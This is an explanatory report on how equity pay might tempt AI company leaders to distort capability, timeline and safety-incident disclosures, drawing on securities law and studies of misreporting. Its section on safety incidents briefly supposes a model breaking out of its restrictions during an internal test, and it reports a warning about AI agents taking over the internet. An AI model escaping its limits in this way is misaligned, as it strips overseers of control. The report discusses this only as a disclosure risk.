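# Equity pay for AI company leaders and the honesty of their companies' disclosures

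## How pay in shares could change what an AI company says

Most large companies pay their senior leaders partly in shares or promises of shares, so that the leaders grow richer when the share price rises. An equity incentive is any part of a leader's wealth or pay that moves with the share price, including a founder's original holding as well as yearly awards. Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi, in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives*, date the rapid spread of share pay to the early 1990s. Economists still disagree about whether it makes managers serve the owners better or tempts them to deceive the market, and it may well do both.

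Pay in shares could be a problem at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their value depends on what investors believe about products that do not exist yet, and the companies hold most of the evidence, from test results to records of what went wrong. No study has yet measured whether share pay changes what AI companies disclose about safety. The concern is based on theory, research into false accounts in other industries, and the examples of a few AI companies whose leaders hold very different kinds of stake.

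### The forms of share pay

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a chief executive holds 1,000 options to buy at $100 while the shares trade at $125. Using them today would bring in $25,000. If the shares fall to $75, the options bring in nothing, but the executive owes nothing.

Restricted stock is shares, or promises of shares, that the holder keeps only if she meets stated conditions, usually staying in the job. A leader's 1,000 restricted shares are worth $125,000 when the price is $125 and still worth $75,000 if it drops to $75. Promised shares or options vest when they become the holder's own. If those 1,000 shares vest in four equal yearly parts and the leader quits after two years, she keeps 500 and forfeits the rest.

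Under a market-value milestone, a leader earns shares when the company's total stock market value reaches a set figure. If a company has 100 million shares and a milestone of $15 billion, its leader earns nothing at $149 a share and the whole award at $150. The leader may not own the shares until years later. According to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), shares that Elon Musk earns in the first five years of that award vest only seven and a half years after the grant.

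Researchers describe a leader's whole position with two numbers. Delta is how much the leader's wealth changes when the share price changes by one per cent. For 1,000 shares at $125, that is $1,250. Vega is how much the leader's wealth changes when the share price becomes more volatile, and here options and shares part ways. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and will end the year at either $90 or $110, with even odds. A thousand options with a fixed price of $100 will pay $5,000 on average. Now let some gamble widen the two outcomes to $50 and $150. The average share price has not moved, so an ordinary shareholder gains nothing on average, yet the options now pay $25,000 on average. An option holder can therefore profit from a bold claim that is as likely to wreck the share price as to lift it. (Misreporting means publishing accounts that break accounting rules, whether by intent or by error.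 One large study, which focused on restatements linked to fraud, misrepresentation or an official investigation so as to leave out honest errors, found vega a better predictor of misreporting than delta.)

### When a false statement pays

In money terms, a leader gains from a false statement if

stake × temporary rise in company value > chance of detection × penalty + loss on shares still held when the truth comes out

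Detection here means proving that the leader lied, but the truth can come out without that proof. If a model cannot do what the company claimed, customers will eventually be disappointed and the share price will fall, even if no one shows that the leader knew.

In a hypothetical example, a company is worth $100 billion when its disclosures are honest, and its leader owns one per cent. A false claim raises the company's value by $10 billion for a few months, which adds $100 million to the leader's stake. The chance of detection is 20 per cent and the penalty, counting fines and the lost job, is $200 million, so the expected penalty is $40 million. Whether the leader can expect to profit from the claim depends on how much of the stake they sell while the price is inflated.

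| What the leader does | Gain ($m) | Expected penalty ($m) | Loss on shares still held ($m) | Net result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells everything at the peak | 100 | 40 | 0 | +60 |
| Sells half at the peak | 100 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Sells nothing | 100 | 40 | 100 | −40 |
| Sells nothing, but the peak triggers a milestone award | 300 | 40 | 100 | +160 |

With these figures, the leader gains from lying if they can sell more than 40 per cent of the stake before the truth comes out. The threshold is higher if exposure also damages the company's credibility. For example, if the company's value settles at $95 billion instead of returning to $100 billion, the leader has to sell more than 60 per cent.

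The last row assumes a milestone at $110 billion that releases a further 0.2 per cent of the company to the leader. Once the board has certified the milestone, the leader keeps those shares for good, and they are worth $200 million even after the company's value has fallen back to $100 billion. A leader can therefore profit from a short-lived peak without selling any shares. Boards can make this harder by averaging the market value over several months or by also requiring a product or profit target. Late vesting makes the leader wait and exposes the award to later falls in the price, but it doesn't remove the gain, because shares that the leader would not have earned with honest disclosures are still worth having at a lower price. Only a second test of the company's value, or a rule for taking the shares back, does that.

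*Misreporting Corporate Performance* (Bebchuk and Bar-Gill, 2002) develops this logic more fully with a model in which investors price shares knowing that managers may lie. In the model, managers misreport more when they are allowed to sell more of their holdings early. Prompt disclosure of their sales reduces the problem but does not end it, because investors cannot tell whether a manager is selling to profit from an inflated price or simply needs cash.

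Their model also explains why holding shares for a long time weakens the temptation to lie without removing it. A company that investors overvalue can raise money on better terms. Suppose the company above, worth $100 billion but priced at $110 billion, sells $10 billion of new shares. The cash raises the company's real value to $110 billion, and the new investors own a twelfth of it, worth about $9.2 billion. The existing owners gain the difference, and a leader with one per cent gains roughly $8 million without selling any shares. That is well below the $40 million expected penalty, so in this example cheaper capital alone would not justify the lie. But the motive grows with the amount raised, and training frontier models takes a great deal of capital. Bebchuk and Bar-Gill also expected more trouble at companies whose value lies mainly in future growth, because a small piece of current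 news can greatly change estimates of that growth. Frontier developers fit that description, although the model predates them by two decades.

The inequality leaves out several reasons a leader might say something false. A founder with billions may care more about being first than about another $100 million, and some people believe the false statements they make. A leader on a flat salary can also lie to keep the job or keep the company funded.

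### The case that shares keep leaders honest

The standard economic argument for share pay implies that it should encourage honesty. A salaried manager spends other people's money and bears little of the loss when things go badly. If that manager instead holds a large stake and must wait a long time before selling, few people will lose more when a lie is exposed. The third row of the table illustrates this theory. *Overvalued Equity* (Lambert, 2006) quotes Warren Buffett taking the long-term owner's view in Berkshire Hathaway's 1988 annual report. He wanted the company's shares to trade close to what the business was worth, and overvaluation bothered him as much as undervaluation. Lambert considers him an anomaly among managers, most of whom act as if a higher price were always better.

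*Pay for Short-Term Performance* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) blames the accounting scandals of the early 2000s on the technology bubble of the late 1990s and argues that the evidence on pay is compatible with classical incentive theory. If share pay goes wrong mainly when markets are speculative, the risk at AI companies depends largely on whether their valuations are speculative too.

In a model by Benmelech and colleagues, share pay encourages a chief executive to work hard while the company is growing and to hide the slowdown when it comes, especially in fast-growing companies. Growth slows at an unknown date, and only the chief executive sees it happen. Announcing the slowdown would immediately cut the share price and the chief executive's wealth, but hiding it requires bad investments to keep up the appearance of growth, until the cash runs out and the price crashes. Their calibration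 suggests that most firms should keep share pay below 40 per cent of total pay and add a bonus for leaders who reveal bad news. They do not recommend abolishing share pay, and neither do Christopher Armstrong and Daniel Taylor, the accounting professors behind the Wharton example, who warn that owners would also lose the useful risk-taking it encourages.

### Capability, timeline and safety incidents

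The temptation is stronger for some kinds of statements than for others. A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do now, and a timeline claim is one about when a system will be able to do something. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or escaped or broke the limits set for it. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, divided investors' complaints about self-driving cars in a similar way, although its "Safety Statements" were claims about how safe the technology was rather than reports of accidents.

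Pay in shares should encourage leaders to make stronger claims about what their models can do. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can check these claims fairly well because any customer can try the task, so an outright lie would soon be exposed. It is harder for them to check claims about unreleased models, or to notice when a true claim is selective, such as a score from the one test on which the model did best.

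Pay in shares is likely to push timeline claims towards earlier dates, and it gives a company whose progress has slowed a reason to keep quiet about the slowdown. Nobody can check a date until it arrives. A missed date then proves only that the forecast was wrong, and the leader may already have sold shares or collected an award. The chance of detection in the inequality is therefore close to zero, which makes timeline claims the least risky kind of statement to distort.

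Pay in shares gives leaders a reason to stay silent about a safety incident, delay disclosing it or describe it mildly, because disclosure could lower the share price. Outsiders can check the company's account more easily when an incident harms the public, because there are victims and witnesses. When a model breaks out of its restrictions during an internal test, the only evidence may be the company's own logs.

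The effect of general warnings about danger on a company's share price is harder to predict, since a dangerous model is also a powerful one. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. An investor could take that as a reason to sell or as a forecast of an extraordinarily valuable product. So a leader's alarming statements about AI in general are weak evidence of candour about particular incidents.

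### What US securities law counts as a lie

The penalty in the inequality comes largely from securities law. The main US ban on securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule's text, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* in the eCFR, prohibits anyone buying or selling a security, or speaking in connection with such a trade, from making an untrue statement of a material fact or leaving out a material fact needed to keep their other statements from misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, an omitted fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Because the test protects investors, an incident can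 matter a great deal to the public and still be immaterial if it would not affect the investment.

The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. An AI company does not break this ban merely by never mentioning a containment failure, but it may if it tells investors that its containment has worked well and leaves out the failure. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements, and a separate statute creates liability for omitting required facts from the registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public.

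Courts also dismiss complaints about puffery, meaning praise too vague to be false. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, describe a suit over General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. The judge dismissed complaints about the phrase "fully driverless" but allowed those about "Level 4 autonomy", because the second phrase has a technical definition that the court could not assess at that stage. In another case, the software company GitLab won dismissal partly because it had introduced its statements with phrases such as "we believe". Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond with vaguer descriptions. That would benefit leaders with shares to sell and leave the public less informed.

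The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast or other forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as such and attached meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. It does not require the company to update an outdated forecast. The protection covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The law professor Amanda Rose argues that this exclusion stops companies from making nearly all public projections around an IPO. Companies that the statute does not protect can rely on "bespeaks caution", a similar doctrine developed by judges, which Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says is available to both public and private companies.

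Investors who overcome these obstacles must still show intent or extreme recklessness. In the Tesla case, the Ninth Circuit held that Musk's financial motive was not enough, alone or combined with the other allegations. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it shows that courts may give little weight to the incentive itself.

### Why private companies publish less

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, but they have different reporting requirements. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*, a company without a public offering has to register and start reporting once it lists shares on an exchange, or once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders (or 500 who are not accredited investors, a category for wealthy or professional investors). A company can raise billions from a few funds and stay below the holder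 thresholds.

Pollman (2021), in *Private Company Lies*, finds that private markets receive relatively light fraud scrutiny and enforcement even though the antifraud rule covers them. Winship, in *Private Company Fraud*, points out that fewer public filings leave regulators with less information to detect fraud. Fraud is therefore probably less likely to be detected at a private AI company than at a listed one. But the private company's leaders may have fewer opportunities to sell their shares, which would give them less reason to mislead investors.

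A stock market listing brings new disclosure duties. When Anthropic filed for its IPO in October 2026, 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, by Ortutay's count. One risk Anthropic listed was that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. These duties may soon shrink. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) reports a proposal to let newly public companies avoid the most demanding disclosure rules for up to five years. Long lists of risks can also protect the companies that write them. In the Tesla case, the judges treated the company's repeated warnings about delays as evidence against fraudulent intent.

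## Stock options and false accounts at US companies

From 1974 to 1986, the average US chief executive gained only about $3 for every $1,000 increase in shareholder wealth. Critics argued that this weak incentive led managers to spend shareholders' money on making their companies bigger rather than more valuable. Boards responded with large grants of shares and options. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) cites figures showing that the median chief executive's exposure to the share price tripled between 1980 and 1994 and doubled again by 2000. Soon afterwards Enron, Tyco, WorldCom and other large companies turned out to have published false accounts.

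In April 2002, the SEC sued Xerox, the copier maker, over false accounts. Under the settlement, Xerox had to restate its accounts for 1997 to 2001, which cut its reported revenue by $2.1 billion and its reported profit by $1.4 billion. During those years its chief executive exercised options worth more than $20 million, almost three times as much as in the previous five years. But share prices were generally high in the late 1990s, and leaders of honest companies were exercising options too. To find out whether options were linked to false accounts, researchers had to compare companies like Xerox with companies that had not cheated.

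### Three signs of misreporting

Nobody can observe misreporting directly, so researchers use three indirect measures. One uses accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash. A company that sells on credit, for example, has to guess how many customers will never pay, and an optimistic guess raises this year's profit. Researchers estimate the accruals that a company with the same size, sales growth and equipment would normally report, and treat the remainder as a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. This measure can detect misreporting that nobody has caught, but it also picks up honest differences in judgement.

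Restatements are stronger evidence if researchers exclude innocent mistakes. SEC enforcement actions over accounting are stronger still, but they are rare because the agency has limited staff and probably pursues the biggest cases.

### Studies that found a link

Bergstresser and Philippon used accruals. They measured each chief executive's incentives with a ratio:

gain from a 1% rise = 0.01 × share price × (shares held + options held)

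incentive ratio = gain from a 1% rise ÷ (gain from a 1% rise + salary + bonus)

A chief executive who has $50 million of shares and options and earns $1.5 million a year in salary and bonus gains $500,000 from a one per cent rise in the share price. The ratio is that gain divided by the sum of the gain and the annual pay, which is 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 25 per cent, close to the average in the study. A founder with $10 billion of shares and a $1 million salary would have a ratio of 99 per cent, far above that of most people in the study.

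Bergstresser and Philippon's data cover 1994 to 2000. Among companies with less than $1 billion of assets, they compared a chief executive a quarter of the way up the ranking (a ratio of 8.3 per cent) with one three-quarters of the way up (34.5 per cent). The company with the stronger incentives had accruals larger by about 3 per cent of its assets, or 2 per cent after adjusting for size, age, industry, volatility and several other traits. This is a substantial difference, since accruals averaged 8.9 per cent of assets. In larger companies the adjusted effect was about a fifth as big. They counted accruals in either direction, because reporting profit early reduces profit later, so these figures measure how much managers moved profit between years rather than how much they inflated it.

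The study also found that chief executives sold their own shares worth about 0.12 per cent of the company in ordinary years, and about 0.31 per cent in years when the company's accruals were in the highest tenth. Most of that gap remained after adjustment for other differences between companies. A similar gap in option exercises shrank after the adjustment and was no longer statistically significant.

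Fast-growing companies may both pay more in shares and have larger accruals for innocent reasons, which could bias the results. Bergstresser and Philippon adjusted for the ratio of each company's market value to its book value, a rough measure of expected growth, but they concede that some of this bias may remain.

Their ratio also combines shares and options. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, separated them and found that companies were more likely to misreport the more their chief executive's options gained from a rise in the share price. They found no such link for shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts or salary and bonus. A leader with a large block of ordinary shares also profits from a higher price, so if this result is right, the problem lies in the shape of an option's payoff.

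The working paper *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?* (Kedia, 2003) compared 224 companies that had restated their accounts between 1997 and mid-2002 with companies of similar size in the same industries. Companies with large, bad-news restatements had granted their top executives about 50 per cent more options in the five years beforehand than their counterparts had. Companies in the top fifth by size of option grants were twice as likely to restate as those in the bottom fifth. This second comparison does not adjust for other differences between the companies, which could explain part of the doubling.

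*Incentives to Cheat* (Harris and Bromiley, 2007) also found more restatements where options made up a larger share of total pay. Baber, Kang and Liang studied nearly the same question over the same years and did not find a similar link.

Researchers also disagree about which options raise the risk of misstatement. An option is in the money when the share price is above the fixed price, so exercising it would be profitable, and out of the money when the share price is below it. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, found that misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive held very large amounts of in-the-money options. Misstatements were also more common at companies raising new debt or equity, which fits Bebchuk and Bar-Gill's argument about cheaper capital.

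Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, blame out-of-the-money options for false accounts. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people gamble more readily to escape a loss than to add to a gain. Executives tend to count options as part of their wealth from the day they receive them. When the share price drops below the options' fixed price, they feel poorer and can inflate the accounts to try to recover the loss. Executives whose options are well in the money have gains to protect and should be more cautious.

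Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,532 US companies from 1996 to 2001, of which 225 had overstated their earnings. In their fullest model, raising the number of out-of-the-money options by one standard deviation, or about four times the average holding, multiplied the odds of manipulation by about ten. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly two to roughly sixty. They also report that chief executives who owned more shares manipulated less, but this finding looks shaky. Their table gives an estimate of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.51, which would not normally be statistically significant, although they mark it as significant.

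The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share data. Kedia, like Zhang and colleagues, started with the US General Accounting Office's list of 919 restatement announcements and looked the companies up in the same pay database. Their final samples had 224 and 225 companies, so they probably studied nearly the same scandals. Their results are best read as two analyses of one wave of false accounts at large companies during a stock market bubble.

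### Studies that found none

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link Between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with others of similar size in the same industry, and found no relation between fraud and delta. Johnson, Ryan and Tian (2009) studied a largely overlapping set of cases but found a strong link between the two for shares that executives were free to sell.

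Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted ten recent studies of the relationship. Eight had found some positive link, but they differed on whether it came from options, restricted stock or freely held shares. Armstrong and his colleagues suspected that the usual comparisons were too crude. If young technology companies pay heavily in options and also restate their results more often because their business is hard to account for, options will be correlated with restatements even if they don't cause them.

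Matching is a way to deal with this. For every company whose leader has strong incentives, the researcher looks for one that resembles it in every measurable respect except the leader's incentives. Because no two companies are alike on twenty traits, the researcher combines the traits into a single number, the level of incentives such a company would be expected to give. Armstrong and colleagues (2010) calculated this number from company size, growth prospects, debt, the chief executive's time in office and many features of the board. They then sorted companies into five levels of delta and paired those with similar expected incentives but different actual ones. This gave them 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005, from a database that covered more than twice as many companies as the one most earlier researchers had used.

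They checked for restatements linked to manipulation, shareholder lawsuits over the accounts and SEC enforcement actions. Overall, they found little sign that companies with stronger incentives had more of any of these, and in several comparisons those companies had fewer. Among pairs one level apart, 153 companies with the weaker incentives had a restatement the following year, against 119 with the stronger. In the top two levels, 29 companies with the weaker incentives faced SEC enforcement, against 9 with the stronger. On these figures, leaders with more wealth tied to the share price are, if anything, slightly more honest, as the traditional argument for share pay predicts.

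The small contrasts between paired companies are a weakness of the design. The two companies were only one level apart in 72 per cent of pairs, and three or more levels apart in fewer than 5 per cent. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about leaders whose stakes are far larger than those at similar companies.

Matching also cannot remove hidden bias, the distortion from traits that nobody recorded. People who enjoy risk may seek out companies that offer risky pay, and they may also be readier to cheat. A researcher comparing two companies that match on every recorded trait could then blame the pay for cheating that came from one leader's appetite for risk. Armstrong and colleagues (2010) calculated how strong such an unseen trait would have to be to overturn their results. In one comparison, 55 companies with weaker incentives restated their accounts the following year, as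 did 31 with stronger ones. If an unrecorded trait had made one company in each pair just 1.37 times as likely as the other to have the weaker incentives, that difference would barely have counted as evidence. They judged the enforcement result to be much less sensitive to hidden bias, but it rests on 38 cases.

They also re-examined the earlier period studied by Erickson and colleagues, using the same kind of sample. The standard method again found no link between incentives and fraud. A version better suited to matched data found more fraud where incentives were highest. Their own pairing method gave the same result, although hidden bias could easily explain it. The link may therefore have been real in the 1990s and faded afterwards. That would fit the view of Bolton and colleagues that share pay causes problems mainly in speculative markets. It would also fit the introduction of the Sarbanes-Oxley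 Act, which from 2002 required chief executives to sign off their company's accounts personally.

### Delta, vega and the dispute between the studies

Two of the same researchers offered a partial explanation for the conflict in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013). The paper argues that most earlier work mistakenly concentrated on delta, the reward for a higher share price, and ignored vega, the reward for a more volatile one.

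Misreporting raises the share price for a while but risks a crash. Earlier research cited by Armstrong and colleagues (2013) found that companies lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value after SEC enforcement actions. A high delta increases both the leader's possible gain and possible loss, so it is unclear in theory whether it encourages a risk-averse leader to misreport. A high vega does encourage misreporting, because it makes the leader less worried about the extra risk.

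Two executives might each hold 1,000 options at a company whose shares trade at $100. One can buy shares at a fixed price of $20, so she could make $80,000 today. If a scandal cut the share price by 38 per cent, she would lose $38,000 of that. The other has a fixed price of $100. His options would bring in nothing either today or after the scandal, so he would lose only the chance of a later gain. Daniel Taylor, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that an executive in the second situation is "in a real position to take risk".

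The team tested the idea on 2,446 US companies from 1992 to 2009, averaging the incentives of the five best-paid executives at each. When they looked at delta alone, they reproduced the old disagreement, with ordinary regressions mostly showing a link to misreporting and matched pairs showing none. Vega predicted misreporting whichever method they used. When they included both in the same regression, vega's effect remained and delta's nearly disappeared. Executives with a high delta had looked more likely to misreport mainly because they also tended to have a high vega.

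| Sign of misreporting | Average in the sample | Increase from the lowest to the highest tenth of companies by vega |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement linked to fraud, misrepresentation or an investigation | 3% of company-years | 3 percentage points |
| SEC enforcement action | 2% of company-years | 2 percentage points |
| Unexplained accruals (three methods) | 7.7% to 12.2% of assets | 1.7% to 4.9% of assets |

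These effects are large relative to the averages, but even in the group with the highest vega, the great majority of companies had no fraud-related restatement or enforcement action. The difference was smaller in matched pairs, where about 3 per cent of the companies with high vega had a fraud-related restatement, compared with 2 per cent of the companies they were matched with.

The researchers also followed the same companies over time and found that misreporting was more common after years in which a company's executives had a higher vega. The pattern held when they tracked individual chief executives. This makes it harder to attribute the misreporting to a permanent trait, such as an executive's appetite for risk or a lax company culture, but a factor that changes from year to year could still explain it. For example, a board that expects a turbulent period might grant more options just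 before it starts.

They then asked whether the board or the stock market was responsible for the vega. An option's vega changes as the share price moves, so an executive can end up with a high vega that the board didn't intend. For newly granted options, they found that vega on the day of the grant predicted misreporting, but changes in vega later that year did not. This suggests that boards can influence misreporting through the option terms they choose.

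The incentives of the top five executives as a group mattered more than those of the chief executive alone. Once the researchers accounted for the group's incentives, the chief executive's own delta and vega added no explanatory power. Options held by other top executives could therefore still encourage false accounts at a company whose chief executive holds no shares.

Even after adjusting for vega, the team found more restatements and enforcement actions where executives received more of their pay in shares and options, and where their options were further in the money. The result for options further in the money supports Efendi and colleagues. A theory based on volatility has trouble explaining it, because options far in the money have little vega. Delta also kept a separate effect in one of the many regressions, on SEC enforcement. The companies that contributed most to the gap between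 vega and delta were younger, less profitable and more volatile than the rest, with better growth prospects. Most of these traits describe a frontier developer, but the companies also owned relatively little plant and equipment, unlike a company that builds data centres.

### The frauds nobody found

A deeper problem with all the studies based on restatements or enforcement actions is that they count only the companies that were caught, so any company that misreported without being caught is in the honest comparison group.

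Suppose that 10 per cent of companies misreport, however they pay their leaders, and that the SEC looks harder at companies whose leaders have cashed in a lot of options. If it catches 20 per cent of the misreporting companies in that group but only 10 per cent of those elsewhere, the SEC will have found fraud at 2 per cent of the option-heavy companies and 1 per cent of the others. Options will seem to double the rate of fraud even though they have no effect on it. The opposite error can also occur, because if leaders with the most to lose hide their misreporting more carefully, a real effect will not appear in the data.

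Kedia's findings make the first kind of error plausible. At companies that faced SEC enforcement, executives had exercised more than twice as many options before the restatement as executives at other restating companies, but large option grants were no more common. She attributes the difference to insider-trading law, which gives the SEC a reason to investigate because it covers the sale of shares after an exercise, while no similar rule covered grants.

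Unexplained accruals avoid this problem because they can be measured whether or not a company has been caught. Armstrong and colleagues (2013) found the same result for vega using accruals, restatements and enforcement actions. These measures have different flaws, so uneven policing alone probably does not explain the result. The size of the true effect is unknown, though, because nobody knows how much fraud went undiscovered.

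Executives at the companies that were caught seem to have had plenty of time to sell shares at an inflated price. On average, 31.5 months passed between the misreporting and its detection. In the years that these companies later restated, their top executives took in about twice as much from exercising options as executives elsewhere. Efendi and colleagues had put the multiple for chief executives at more than nine. When a company restates its accounts, its share price falls by about 10 per cent on average within three days, according to a figure that Kedia and Philippon cite.

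### Newer evidence

Most of this research covers the years before 2010. A later paper, posted online by the Frankfurt School, a German business school, examines SEC enforcement cases from 2004 to 2013. It uses the case files to identify the frauds that led to the chief executive being overpaid, which occurred at about 34 per cent of the companies. Those companies gave their chief executives higher deltas and vegas than similar companies with no case against them. The paper found no such link for the other frauds. Grouping all frauds together may therefore have hidden a real effect in some earlier studies.

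However, a chief executive with a lot of performance pay is more likely to end up overpaid when profits are false, whatever the motive was, so sorting the cases by overpayment could produce the link by itself. The paper does suggest that most accounting fraud has causes other than the leader's pay package.

*Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that many studies of cash bonuses predate the reforms that changed how companies design and disclose bonus plans. The option studies are also dated, as their most recent enforcement cases are more than a decade old. The paper also cites an estimate that the average chief executive's bonus incentives are about 27 per cent as strong as those from shares and options. So taking away a leader's shares would remove most of the usual financial temptation, but some would remain if a bonus depended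 on reported results.

### What this predicts for three pay designs

These findings concern financial accounts, which have rules, auditors and a formal procedure for correction. Claims about what an AI model can do have none of these, so leaders may find them easier to distort, and researchers will certainly find the distortions harder to count. The predictions below go beyond the findings because they rely on the assumption that leaders of AI companies have the same motives.

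Ordinary options give the most reason for concern. Boards usually set the fixed price at the share price on the day of the grant, and an option gives its holder a strong reason to welcome risk when the two prices are close. A leader with many recent options should therefore be more willing to make a bold claim that could backfire. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the temptation grows when the share price falls below the fixed price, for instance after a rival releases a better model.

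Plain shares, which have a high delta and almost no vega, look safer than options. Burns and Kedia found no link between misreporting and ordinary shares or restricted stock, and the matched pairs from 2001 to 2005 suggested a slight link between shares and honest reporting. The main contrary evidence comes from Johnson, Ryan and Tian, who linked misreporting to shares that executives could sell freely. The risk from plain shares therefore probably rises when a lock-up ends or a company arranges for insiders to sell. Shares may also restrain founders less than other leaders, because someone who would still have several billion dollars after a crash may not be very afraid of losing wealth.

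None of these studies tested awards that pay only at very high company values, so the prediction rests on arithmetic. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its leader will receive 1 per cent of the shares if the value reaches $150 billion. If the company will be worth either $90 billion or $110 billion next year, the award pays nothing. If the leader takes a gamble that makes the outcomes $40 billion or $160 billion, with even odds, the award is worth $800 million on average. The other shareholders gain nothing on average and take on far more risk. An option creates the same kind of incentive, but this award concentrates it at a single company value. A milestone too distant for any plausible gamble to reach would have little effect on the leader's incentive.

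The incentive reverses once the company has passed the milestone but the board has not yet certified it. If the company is worth $160 billion and will end up at either $155 billion or $165 billion, the leader is certain to collect the award, which is worth $1.6 billion on average. If the possible outcomes are instead $110 billion and $210 billion, the average drops to $1.05 billion because the award pays nothing half the time. A leader in that position therefore has reason to avoid anything that could disturb the share price. Such an award would encourage leaders to make bold claims while the company is well short of the milestone, and to stay silent about bad news, including safety incidents, in the months before certification.

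## Share pay, company news and product safety

Studies of news releases, product recalls and workplace injuries are more relevant than research on false accounts to what an AI company says about its models and their safety. But they cover ordinary companies rather than frontier developers, and some measure pressure from investors rather than pay.

### Good news in the month the shares vest

A chief executive who sells shares in a month of good news may have timed the news to help the sale, or may have sold because of the news. Counting sales and announcements cannot show which happened. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by using the dates on which shares vest. In April 2004, for example, the retailer Toys "R" Us gave its chief executive, John Eyler, 20,000 restricted shares. Half were to vest on 1 April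 2006 and the rest a year later. The board could not have known in 2004 whether April 2006 would be a good month for news. If companies still publish more good news in months when shares vest, the likely reason is that the chief executive is about to sell.

Executives tend to sell quickly. Chief executives sold some equity in 57 per cent of the months in which their shares vested. For options the figure was 32 per cent, partly because some were out of the money.

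The researchers sorted 337,547 company news releases into those that managers can time, such as product announcements and conferences, and those with a more or less fixed date, such as earnings reports and annual meetings. In months when a vesting date made a sale likely, companies released 0.57 more items that managers can time, which is 20 per cent above the average of 2.8. The number of fixed-date items did not change. Only positive news reliably increased, while neutral and negative news stayed about the same. Companies also published less positive news in the month before and the month after, so managers seem to have changed the timing of good news rather than invented it.

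The 20 per cent figure is the estimated effect of an expected sale. The method scales up the extra news in vesting months to get this figure, because vesting raised the chance of a sale by only about 11 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. The difference between a vesting month and any other month works out at about 0.06 news items, or 2 per cent.

Two checks make it less likely that the company calendar explains the result. The extra news did not appear when the only equity vesting was options well out of the money, which nobody would exercise. Nor did it appear around a fake vesting date six months after the real one. Researchers found the reverse pattern before option grants, according to a University of South Carolina summary. A chief executive benefits from a low share price at that point because it usually sets the options' exercise price. From 2009 to 2013, press releases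 were less positive in the six weeks before a grant, and share returns were 1.31 per cent lower than at similar companies.

Timing the news earns most executives little. After a release in a vesting month, the share price rose by 0.40 per cent more than expected over 16 days, and part of that gain had disappeared after 31 days. The average chief executive had $5.26 million of equity vesting each year, so the gain is $21,040. Edmans and his co-authors do not claim to have found a major conflict between executives and shareholders. But the same price rise would earn $4 million for a leader selling $1 billion of shares. Moving the date of an announcement is legal, and investors did not seem to discount news from chief executives who had timed it before.

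The news that managers could time included product announcements, so the result should apply to the date of a model release. A leader with shares about to vest has a reason to delay a launch by a few weeks or to bring it forward. A delay does little harm, but an earlier launch could cut into safety testing. The study did not examine whether the products were ready or the announcements true. It also gives no sign that leaders withhold bad news before they sell, because negative releases were no less common in vesting months. At a private company, the relevant dates are those on which the company lets insiders sell.

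### AI talk without AI hiring

Some companies may tell investors they are investing in AI when they are not, which is a worse distortion than moving a true announcement by a month. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) looked for this in 721 listed US companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured what companies said by counting AI terms in executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls and using a language model to pick out remarks about the company's own AI investment. As a measure of actual AI investment, he used employees' résumés to estimate the share of each company's jobs that involved AI.

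Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to employ more AI staff. Over the whole period, however, when Li compared each company with its own past, talk about AI did not predict hiring in the following two years. Of the two, only hiring predicted AI patents. In a later conference poster, Li counted 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI investment and then hired no AI staff for two years.

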